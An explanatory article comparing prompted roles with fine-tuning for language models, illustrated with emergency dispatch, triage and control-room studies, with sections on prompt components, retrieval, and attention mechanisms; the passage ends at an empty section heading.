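# Giving language models task roles by prompt instead of fine-tuning, and how reliable such roles are

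## What is a prompted role, and how does it differ from fine-tuning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train these models on enormous amounts of writing, without a particular job in mind. An organisation that wants to use a model for one job can prepare it in two main ways. It can describe the job in the prompt, the text the model receives each time someone uses it, which gives the model a prompted role. Or it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the job.

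Suppose an emergency centre wants a language model to answer calls, such as one from a woman whose father has collapsed in a house whose number she doesn't know. The model has to get an address, find out whether he is conscious, send an ambulance, and talk her through chest compressions if necessary. To prepare the model by prompt, the centre writes that it is to act as a call-taker, lists the questions in order, and adds the protocol for unconscious patients and perhaps two or three transcripts of calls that went well. The model receives all of this together with the woman's words, but the model itself does not change. To prepare it by fine-tuning, the centre gathers thousands of past calls with the right responses and runs a training program on them, which alters the model until its responses resemble those in the records. The fine-tuned model can then work with much shorter instructions,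 or none.

Prompting and fine-tuning can be used together, since a fine-tuned model still takes a prompt. But they act on different things, and explaining the difference requires a few terms.

### Weights, tokens and the context window

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that together determine its output for a given input. Pre-training, the first stage of a model's development, sets their values. A training program runs through a vast collection of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights after errors to make the right token slightly more probable. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the general view that a model acquires some knowledge of language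 and the world by repeating this task many times. Anything a model has learned about cardiac arrest before it receives a prompt is stored in its weights.

Most people use these models through a chat window. Developers mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The developer's software sends text to the company that runs the model and receives text back. A call centre's software could do this after every sentence a caller speaks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as functions without memory. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to send the instructions and the conversation so far each time. The paper calls the software around a model its harness, and building the prompt is one of the harness's tasks.

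The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Instructions, protocols, past calls and the live conversation all have to fit in it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly three pages; many current models accept hundreds of times as much.

The position of an instruction within the block matters. Role instructions usually go in the system prompt, which whoever deploys the model writes in advance and which comes before the user's messages. In the example, the deployer is the emergency centre and the user is the woman on the phone, who never sees the system prompt.

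### What changes and what stays fixed

In-context learning is when a model adapts to a task using the contents of its prompt, without any change to its weights. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its pre-training.

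Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a formal definition. Let x be the new query, M the model, and C the context, which consists of an optional instruction and k solved examples. The model scores every candidate answer y, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score. In slightly simplified notation:

P(y | x) = f(M, C, x, y)

In hospital triage, x would be a description of the patient and the candidates would be the levels of an urgency scale. C would contain the rules of the scale and descriptions of k earlier patients, each with the level a nurse assigned. A developer who works by prompt changes only C, whereas fine-tuning changes the model M.

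The solved examples in a prompt are past cases, and the prompt is named for how many it contains. A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many fit in GPT-3's context window. Dong and colleagues point out that "few-shot learning" elsewhere in machine learning means adjusting a model's parameters on a small number of examples, whereas few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged.

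Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on task data. For each example, the training program compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and a new dataset for every task. The fine-tuned model is in effect a second model with its own weights.

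LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction has 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4 per cent as many. LoRA counts as fine-tuning, even though the original weights stay the same, because the correction changes what the model computes from the same prompt.

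In retrieval, software searches a store of documents or past cases for those closest to the current query and adds them to the prompt. It commonly measures closeness by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In the example, the words "collapsed" and "breathing oddly" would bring up the protocol for unconscious patients but not the one for burns.

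An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Researchers use judges because conversations have no set of correct answers to grade against, and because having doctors or dispatchers read thousands of transcripts is slow and expensive.

### From few-shot prompts to plain-language roles

Before 2020, researchers normally pre-trained one model and then fine-tuned it for each task. Brown and colleagues identify GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters that could take a task from its input text, as a forerunner of their own approach. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. They demonstrated few-shot prompting at scale by testing it on more than two dozen datasets, giving it every task and example as text without updating its weights. But GPT-3 was still built to continue text, so a prompt usually looked like a document with a pattern to complete. Instruction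 tuning changed this by fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a plain request. Dong and colleagues describe an early case, FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters trained on over 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. Later projects used more than 1,000 tasks. Developers could describe a job to these models in plain language, and roles written this way became common. Such models can take on a role without further fine-tuning partly because their makers have already fine-tuned them once to follow instructions in general.

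### The role statement and the role prompt

Prompts for a job tend to open with a role statement, a sentence that names the job, such as "You are an emergency operator." The role prompt is the whole text that sets up the job: the role statement, instructions, past cases and retrieved documents.

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, prints a system prompt of about 300 words. Only about thirty of them, under the heading "Role", present the model as an expert triage nurse with more than twenty years of experience. The rest contains the task (giving an urgency score from 1 to 5), a ban on assumptions beyond the information in the patient's profile, criteria for each of the five levels, a warning against using level 2 for mild pain or routine complaints, and an output format with a score and a short justification. The patient's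 complaint, age and vital signs are in the user's message.

Without the thirty-word role statement, the model still has the task, the criteria and the format. If the other 270 words are deleted instead, it has only a job title and must rely on its weights for the rest, including what a level 3 patient is. An experiment that adds a role statement to an otherwise unchanged prompt therefore measures only the effect of that statement. If the answers do not improve, that doesn't show that written job instructions are useless. And if a system with a full role prompt works well, the role statement may not have contributed.

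The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a one-sentence persona with a longer role prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives "role prompt" and "persona prompt" as an example of terms with conflicting definitions. Xiao and Zhu mention that people sometimes use "system prompt" for a single opening sentence about being a computer scientist. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes persona and role prompting as an intuitive way of inducing domain-specific behaviour without fine-tuning, which fits a single sentence as well as a ten-page prompt. Developers' own prompts are much closer to the longer kind. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompt templates from real applications, distinguishes seven types of component, including the directive, the constraints and the output format.

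"Persona" can also mean a fictional or demographic role, which *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* separates from expert roles. Emergency work uses both kinds. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026), a model plays the caller so that human trainees can practise. Trainers choose from 57 types of incident and 100 combinations of age, emotional state, command of the language and vulnerability. A simulated caller should be realistic and may well be confused or wrong about the facts, but a model acting as the call-taker has to be right.

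Two weaknesses of prompted roles are prompt sensitivity and role drift. Prompt sensitivity is how much results change when someone alters a prompt in ways that should not matter, such as its layout. Role drift is the weakening of an assigned role or its rules as a conversation goes on.

### The jobs behind "emergency operator"

Researchers have given models at least four jobs that could go by this name, and they have less in common than the name suggests.

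*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the call-taker's job from the opening example, in simulated calls where a second model plays the caller. It divides a call into six phases: taking the location and the nature of the emergency, assessing the scene, dispatching help, updating the responders, giving instructions such as how to perform CPR, and closing the call. The call-taker model is given call-handling protocols and transcripts of real 911 calls at the start. At every turn, a classifier assigns the conversation to one of 32 chief complaints (the main problem behind the call), or to a fallback category if there is too little information, and the software adds the matching protocol to the prompt. The role prompt therefore changes during the call and contains much more than "You are an emergency operator."

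Emergency centres have so far given AI narrower work, whatever mix of prompting and training the systems use. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (August 2026) reports that an AI tool in New Orleans takes 911 calls only when all the human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported. The tool checks whether the call concerns the same crash and passes any other call to a person. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (October 2026) describes an AI call-taker in Lake County that handled more than 35,000 calls within months. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reported that Salt Lake Valley's centre planned to launch an assistant for routine non-emergency calls on 4 December 2026, with trained dispatchers still answering 911.

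*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital triage nurse asks for the chief complaint, takes vital signs and a short history, and assigns an urgency level. The usual scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index, used at roughly 80 to 94 per cent of hospitals according to Zhang. Level 1 is for patients who need a physician immediately, and level 2 is for high-risk cases. For stable patients, the level depends on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, they will need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4, and none for level 5. Rating a case as less urgent than it is, called under-triage, can delay treatment for someone who cannot wait. Srirag and colleagues prompt a model for a level on this index at five points in a conversation between nurse and patient, starting just after the chief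 complaint. Because the model's output is one number, researchers can compare it directly with a nurse's, which they cannot do with a whole phone call.

*A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTaskTree, a system in which language models advise nuclear control-room operators during an accident. It is built around event trees, a tool from risk analysis. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works, until every branch ends with the reactor core intact or melted. EvoTaskTree uses six agents (models with separate role prompts) in three pairs. The first pair identifies the variant of the accident, the second lists the tree's events in order, and the third recommends actions to the operators. In each pair, one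 agent produces the answer and the other checks it, so half of the agents are LLM judges. The software stores the answers that passed and those that failed, and retrieves the most similar of each as examples for the next case. This is few-shot prompting with retrieval, because the weights never change and the prompt contains past cases, although Xiao and colleagues call filling the store "training" and the whole method "zero-shot".

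*From Prompts to Protection* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that flies over a disaster area and collects readings from ground sensors, while a language model on a nearby server chooses its direction and speed and schedules the data collection. The system prompt gives the model the role of "data collector", and a separate task description contains the goal, input data, rules, required output and feedback. After each decision, the drone or the server measures the results, such as how much data was lost in transmission, and these figures go into the next prompt. The established alternative is deep reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. The paper therefore compares the prompted model mainly with such controllers, and only in passing with a fine-tuned language model.

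## What goes into the prompt, and what does each part add?

Role prompts vary in length and subject, but most combine some of the same seven parts. The table below shows all seven in a short example prompt for the call about the collapsed father. A real centre would take the medical wording from its own protocols.

| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role statement | You are an emergency operator taking calls for an ambulance service. |
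| Task and rules | Get the address first. Then find out whether the patient is awake and whether he is breathing normally. Count gasping or snoring as not breathing normally. If he is neither awake nor breathing normally, send an ambulance at priority 1 and begin chest-compression instructions. Ask one question at a time. Do not guess at a diagnosis. |
| Output format | Return three fields: the next sentence to speak, the priority from 1 to 5, and the facts still missing. |
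| Past case | A caller's husband slumped over at dinner and made snoring noises. He did not wake when she shook him. Correct decision: priority 1, compressions at once. |
| Retrieved document | Centre protocol, unconscious adult: have the caller lay the patient flat on his back on the floor before compressions start. |
| Current input | The caller's father has collapsed and is breathing oddly. She does not know the house number. |
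| Feedback | The address search for "Mill Lane" returned two streets. The location is unconfirmed. |

The centre writes the first three parts once and uses them for every call. Software supplies the document, the current input and the feedback during the call. A developer can pick a fixed set of past cases or have the software search for suitable ones each time.

Not every system needs all seven parts. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) used prompts that first tell the model it is an experienced healthcare professional, then give the task, the patient's data and the required answer format. Their basic version includes no past cases or documents.

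Researchers usually find out what a part of the prompt contributes by running an ablation, in which they delete that part, leave the rest unchanged, and see how far the score falls.

### Role statement, rules and output format

The role statement is the easiest part to write and contains the least information. In the sample prompt, it establishes little more than that the model is on the operator's side of the call. The rules specify what the operator should decide. For example, the daughter says that her father is "breathing oddly", and a call-taker who accepts that as breathing will not start compressions. The sentence about gasping and snoring establishes how to treat such breathing, which the words "emergency operator" do not do explicitly.

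*PRIME* (2026) reports an ablation on algorithmic reasoning problems, using models with 8, 30 and 120 billion parameters. Deleting the list of constraints lowered the three models' accuracy by 18.4, 9.1 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively. Deleting the worked examples lowered it by 11.7, 4.6 and 2.3 points, and deleting the output format lowered it by 4.6, 2.2 and 0.7.

Judged by error rates, these figures show that the parts of the prompt mattered about as much for the largest model as for the smallest. Without the worked examples, the smallest model's error rate rose from 16.2 to 27.9 per cent and the largest model's from 3.6 to 5.9, an increase of roughly two thirds in each case. Without the constraints, errors more than doubled at every size. The parts seem to matter less as models get bigger because the largest model scored about 96 per cent with the full prompt, so it had few errors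 left to prevent. Error rates are the more useful measure for an emergency centre, where the number of calls that go wrong is what matters. But reasoning puzzles are very different from phone calls, and the ranking of the parts may not carry over.

According to *PRIME*, specifying the output format mainly affects whether software can read the answer and has little effect on the reasoning. For example, a control room's dispatch system that expects a number from 1 to 5 cannot use a paragraph about urgency. Answers in the wrong format are usually rare. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found that at most 2.7 per cent of a model's answers did not match any of the permitted categories.

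### Past cases

Past cases in the prompt show how rules apply to messy descriptions. Zhou and Li's experiment is a fairly clean test of what such cases add, because the prompt already contained definitions of the categories and rules for choosing between them.

Six models sorted 300 messages that patients had sent to a medical website into four categories: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Each model did this with no past cases in the prompt, then with four (one per category), then with twelve (three per category). They were scored by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each category, F1 combines the share of that category's messages that the model found with the share of the model's assignments to that category that were right. Macro-F1 averages the four results, so the rare emergencies count as much as the common minor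 complaints.

The six models' average score rose from 0.351 with no cases to 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. With four cases, four of the models did slightly worse than with none. With twelve, all six did better than with none, but the gains ranged from 0.020 for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 0.101 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 0.475. Qwen3-8B's best score came with four cases. Each score has a margin of error of around 0.05 either way, so the smaller changes may be noise, but Claude Haiku 4.5's gain is less likely to be.

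Even with twelve cases, the models did poorly on the category between a routine appointment and an emergency, where none of the best configurations scored above 0.341. Zhou and Li suggest this may be partly because they deliberately chose unambiguous messages as their past cases. A centre that fills its prompt with textbook cardiac arrests may have the same trouble, since its call-takers also need examples of vague callers and patients who are only somewhat short of breath.

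GPT-4o-mini with twelve cases had the lowest rate of under-triage in the study, at 5.3 per cent of messages, even though it scored only 0.404 overall. Zhou and Li also found that the leading prompted models never rated an emergency two or more levels too low. But the test included only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent.

Adding more examples to a prompt does not always improve accuracy. *A Machine Learning Approach for Emergency Detection in Medical Scenarios* (Akaybicen, Cummings and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which small Llama models labelled 1,000 short phrases as emergencies or not. The model with 3 billion parameters made 9 errors with 8 examples in the prompt, 4 with 10 examples and 23 with 20. The difference between 9 and 4 errors is too small to show that 10 examples is the ideal number, but the rise to 23 looks real.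 A model with 1 billion parameters caught every emergency but also labelled 356 of the 500 harmless phrases as emergencies. Scores above 99 per cent are probably due in part to the test itself, since the researchers used generative AI to write some of the phrases and half of them were emergencies.

Examples can also narrow what a model looks for. In emergency documentation, a model fills in a patient's record from what an ambulance crew says. A couple of sample entries for each field tend to improve the record slightly overall, but they can worsen fields such as past medical history, whose contents vary too much for two samples to represent.

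How much examples of past cases help depends heavily on the task. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which compares 12 models, reports that adding them to the prompt raised scores by an average of 23.9 points on sorting news but only 3.4 on legal text. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse on both tasks when given examples.

Two further results suggest an explanation, the first from structural engineering. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a system that analyses loaded beams using software functions. With its full prompt, the system was right almost every time on three kinds of beam. Without the examples of how to use the functions, its reliability fell to 2.6, 29.6 and 62.3 per cent, mostly because it put points and loads in the wrong places. One complete worked example had an even larger effect. Such examples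 contain conventions that a model is unlikely to guess.

The second result, from *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), concerns current models. In its puzzle, fruit names stand for places on an invented map, and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80 per cent right with 32 examples, and stronger models generally gained a lot from the examples. The researchers had suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not apply to normal use. But it shows that a strong model can still benefit from examples when the task is unfamiliar.

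Examples can make a model perform worse when it has already learned the method. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The models scored lower when the prompt included worked solutions to similar problems than when it included no examples, even though the solutions were in the same style as the models' training text.

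So past cases seem most worth including when they contain something missing from both the instructions and the weights. In the example of the collapsed father, that is more likely to be how this centre records a location when the caller doesn't know the house number than the fact that cardiac arrest is urgent.

### How software picks cases and documents

A centre may have thousands of old calls and hundreds of pages of protocol, far more than it would want in one prompt. Retrieval narrows them down. The list of numbers that represents a text is a vector, and a separate, much smaller program called an embedding model produces it. The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b:

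cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only their directions count. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose that a vector had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns a fall or collapse and one for how much it concerns breathing. The daughter's description might come out as (0.8, 0.6). The store holds two old calls. Case A, the husband who slumped over and snored, is (0.6, 0.8). Case B, a woman who tripped on a kerb and hurt her hip, is (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

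- Case A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Case B: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

If there is room for one case, the software adds A. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning like "breathing" on its own.

Long documents must be split first, because one vector for a whole manual would be too imprecise. *SafeMate* (Jiao, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that gives the public advice in emergencies. It divides official manuals into pieces of about 100 tokens, groups pieces on related subjects, and has a language model summarise each group. It can then retrieve either a detailed passage or a summary. For a question about a chemical spill, it found five passages of federal guidance on staying indoors, closing windows and turning off ventilation.

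A high cosine score means that two texts are about similar things, but one may still not contain the answer to the other. This causes much of the trouble with retrieval.

### When added documents help, and when they hurt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with retrieved documents in the prompt, has on average improved accuracy in medicine. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, that would mean about 76 per cent.

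Adding retrieved documents to the prompt may improve how well answers are supported without making them more correct. Jiao and colleagues compared their retrieval-based assistant with plain GPT-4o on 100 questions about emergency preparedness, with GPT-4 as the judge. For groundedness, meaning how well evidence supports the answer, the assistant scored 4.12 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 2.80. Their correctness scores were almost the same, at 4.74 and 4.73. GPT-4o had no documents to ground its answers in, so the difference in groundedness was largely to be expected. The assistant also ran on a different model, o3-mini, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Still, an answer that a dispatcher can trace to a page of the manual has some value even if it is no more accurate.

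Gaber and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on 2,000 real cases from an American emergency department. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each patient's symptoms, basic details and vital signs, and asked it for the level on the Emergency Severity Index, the likely diagnoses and the right specialists. A second version used the same model but split each case into smaller queries, retrieved the closest matches from 30 million abstracts of medical papers, drafted an answer, and then criticised and revised it.

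| Measure (per cent correct) | Plain prompt | With retrieved abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact urgency level | 64.40 | 65.75 |
| Exact level, or one level too urgent | 82.40 | 77.15 |
| Specialists matched | 78.86 | 77.28 |
| Diagnoses matched | 70.26 | 69.77 |

On the first line, retrieval did better by 27 patients in 2,000, which could be chance. The second line matters more for safety. It counts an answer as acceptable if it is correct or one level too urgent, except for patients at level 1, the top of the scale, where only the correct answer counts. Here retrieval did worse by about 105 patients, because more of its mistakes were either under-triage or ratings at least two levels too urgent. Gaber and colleagues suggest that research papers, whose abstracts the system searched, are unlikely to steer a model towards the more severe of two levels. A triage handbook might have done so.

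The results for specialists and diagnoses are less solid because Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself produced the reference list of specialists and judged whether the diagnoses matched, although four clinicians checked a sample of both. For urgency, the researchers compared the answers with the levels in the hospital's records. The revision loop came with the abstracts, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

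In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) studied where retrieval-augmented generation fails. Eighteen medical experts reviewed 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American medical licensing exam, along with the passages retrieved for each question and the answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave with and without them. Only 21.8 per cent of the top 16 passages contained anything needed for a good answer, and for 31 per cent of the questions, none did. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually sound fell from 68 per cent without the passages to 62 per cent with them.

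Kim and colleagues traced this to two faults. One is that models use irrelevant passages in their answers. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen after citing a study that used 400 mg but was not about dose safety. A question about whether poison ivy is contagious retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its reply.

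The other fault is harder to notice, because the reply is still fluent and has a source attached. When the search failed to find a necessary fact, the models mentioned it less often than they did without any documents, when they had often included it. Llama's answers contained 46.7 per cent of such facts without documents and 39.4 per cent with them. The model seems to have limited its answers to what the retrieved passages covered. In the collapsed-patient call, the software might retrieve a page on fainting, and the model might then leave out an instruction to check for breathing that it would otherwise have given.

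Ordinary retrieval hurt stronger models more. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on five sets of medical exam questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. This is probably because a strong model has already learned most of what is in a medical textbook, so a relevant passage adds little, while an irrelevant one can still mislead it. Kim and colleagues then had a model draft its reasoning and used the draft to write a better search query. They also trained a filter on the experts' ratings to remove irrelevant passages. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher on the exam questions than it did without documents. GPT-5.4 recovered most of its loss but still scored 1.0 point lower than it did without documents.

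Emergency centres still have good reason to include documents. Exam questions test public, settled knowledge, but Kim and colleagues point out that retrieval is most justified for information a model cannot have learned, such as a recent guideline, an institution's own protocol or a patient's records. Most of what a call-taker needs to look up is like this, for example which hospital is taking stroke patients tonight or what this centre tells callers about moving an injured person. Such a collection is also small. The DispatchMAS call-taker chooses its protocol with a classifier, which avoids an open search through millions of passages. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing any retrieval system with the same model without documents, and repeating the comparison whenever the model or the collection changes.

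### Current input and feedback

The current input is the only part every prompt needs, and its contents affect accuracy. Gaber and colleagues ran every case twice, once with the patient's symptoms and basic details and once with vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, added. The vital signs raised the exact accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2 points and of the older Claude 3 Sonnet by 3.3. For the smallest model, Claude 3 Haiku, exact accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but the more lenient score, which also accepts answers one level too urgent, fell by 5.65, so serious errors became more common. A centre that uses a small model for speed should check whether it can handle every reading in the prompt.

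Feedback is information about how earlier decisions turned out. In the sample prompt, it is the result of an address search, and in Emami and colleagues' rescue drone, it is the data loss measured after each move. This kind of feedback lasts for one call or one flight.

Developers can also use feedback to improve the prompt permanently. *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this. The program divides a prompt into four segments (role, context, tasks and output format) and tries it on 150 training examples. A language model then uses the five best and five worst answers to identify which segments seem to be at fault, and writes five new versions of the prompt that mostly change those segments. The program keeps a new version only if it scores better on a separate set of 100 examples. With GPT-4o-mini, the average score over five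 language tasks rose from 0.707 for the starting prompt to 0.828, and the score on school mathematics rose from 0.841 to 0.952. Both models in the study are now old. Since all four segments could change, we also can't tell from the overall gain which one mattered most.

### EvoTaskTree: learning from right and wrong answers

EvoTaskTree, the nuclear control-room system of Xiao and colleagues, combines nearly all of these parts. It uses feedback to build a collection of past cases and retrieval to choose among them. Each of its three tasks (identifying the accident variant, ordering the events and recommending actions) has one agent that answers and a validator agent that checks the answer.

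Both stores start empty. In the practice stage, the answering agent receives an accident and proposes an answer. The validator is instructed to check whether it matches the actual answer. If it doesn't, the software saves the question and the wrong answer in one store, which Xiao and colleagues call the experience base, and the agent tries again. Once the answer is right, the software saves the question and answer in the other store, the record library, and moves on to the next accident. Each task has its own two stores, so that examples from one task don't appear in another.

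For each new accident, the software picks the closest entry in each store by cosine similarity. The prompt then contains one right answer and one wrong answer, optionally with reasons. The role prompt instructs the agent to follow the logic of the right answer and summarise what went wrong in the wrong one. In the final test, the agent retrieves its two examples and answers only once, and human experts mark the result.

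The number of wrong answers in the practice stage shows how hard each task was. When ordering events, the agent gave between 7 and 14 wrong answers while producing 31 right ones. When recommending actions, it gave about 165 wrong answers in one setting and 250 in the other, or between five and eight per accident.

Xiao and colleagues compared four prompts. The bare prompt gave a simple description of the task, and the step-by-step prompt added guidance on how to reason. The third was the full role prompt without any past cases, and the fourth was the whole system. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with reasons included, converted from the paper's percentages to numbers of cases.

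| Prompt | Accident variant | Order of events | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Role prompt alone | 1 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Full system | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The scores for ordering events are 0%, 0%, 43% and 86% as the prompt gets fuller. The first two are zero because GPT-4o misunderstood the step-by-step prompt and did the first task instead of the second, and it did much the same with the bare prompt. The role prompt raised the score largely by explaining the task. This supports writing proper instructions, but it isn't evidence that a role itself makes a model more capable.

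The evidence that past cases help is the rise from 43 to 86 per cent, a difference of three accidents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 49 to 97 per cent for 6 right out of 7, and from about 16 to 75 per cent for 3 out of 7, so the two overlap widely. Both prompts were tested on the same seven accidents, so they can also be compared more directly. Suppose the full system solved the three that the role prompt solved, plus three more. If the two prompts were equally good, the chance that all three differences would favour the same prompt would be one in four, the same as the chance that three tossed coins land alike. The evidence that the full system is better than the bare prompt is stronger. The full system solved six accidents and the bare prompt solved none, and the corresponding chance is one in 32.

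Other results in the paper also weaken the case for the stores. For recommended actions, the full system outscored the role prompt by only one accident, and with the older GPT-3.5 the two scored the same. The abstract's "up to 100 %" accuracy corresponds to 3 out of 3 on the first task, in a version without reasons; with reasons it was 2 out of 3. For ordering events without reasons, the results table gives 71 per cent for the full system, while the discussion gives 86. Xiao and colleagues also chose when to include reasons by comparing results that they attribute to the test dataset, which tends to inflate the final score.

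The test cases may not have been very new to the system either. The second and third tasks used 38 accidents of 11 types, 31 of them for practice. Most of the seven test accidents probably closely resembled one in the record library, in which case the system could do well by adapting the retrieved answer. That would be useful in a control room facing a familiar accident, but less reassuring in the unforeseen emergencies for which Xiao and colleagues designed the system. When they tried each store separately, the store of right answers produced better results on most tasks than the store of wrong answers, which fits this explanation.

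Xiao and colleagues marked only the first step of the model's recommended actions, because the prompts for this task were so long that the model sometimes stopped midway through its answer. In their example, a broken steam line combined with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, the first of six steps is to confirm that the alarm has gone off and that the accident is what it appears to be. The test did not cover later steps such as shutting down the reactor, injecting coolant and isolating the steam line.

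## Why does a prompt change behaviour when the weights stay fixed?

A prompt changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as it processes text. Activations depend on both the weights and the text so far, including the prompt. The weights are like a calculator's circuits, which stay the same whatever sum someone enters, and the activations are like the numbers passing through those circuits. Computing the activations does not change the weights.

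It is harder to explain how a few pages of rules and past cases produce activations that suit a job. Researchers have proposed several accounts, but the review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the mechanisms as still not fully understood.

### How attention draws on the prompt

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every token so far a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies a vector from each token by that token's share, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the rest of the network.

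In the running example, the caller says that her father is "breathing oddly". If the role prompt contains the rule about gasping and snoring, some heads can direct a large share of their attention to that rule when the model processes her words, and the rule then affects the next token. Without the rule, the same heads spread their attention over other text.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write the effect of past cases on a single head as a formula:

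u = w × u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the cases, w is the share of its attention on everything else, and b is what it takes from the cases. Suppose the vectors were single numbers, u′ was 0.2, and the head gave 40 per cent of its attention to cases with an average value of 0.9. Then w is 0.6, b is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the output rises from 0.2 to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.48. The formula only splits a weighted average into two parts, so it is exact for any prompt but does not explain why what heads take from the cases is useful.

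### Induction heads

One explanation is that some attention heads continue patterns. If a call contains "Mill Lane" and later the word "Mill", an induction head gives a large share of its attention to the token that followed "Mill" the first time, which makes "Lane" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one adds to each token information about the token before it, so "Lane" carries a record of having followed "Mill". The later one, the induction head, matches the new "Mill" to that record. This works even for street names the model has never encountered. A looser version that matched similar as well as identical text could continue a series of past cases and decisions.

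Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same short period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, showed little such improvement until the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. Disabling the induction heads in the smallest models removed almost all of their ability to use earlier text in this way.

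Pattern continuation can also cause errors. After the change, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence. They also measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not how well it performed a task from a few examples. This difference became important after researchers found another kind of attention head.

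### Compact representations of a task

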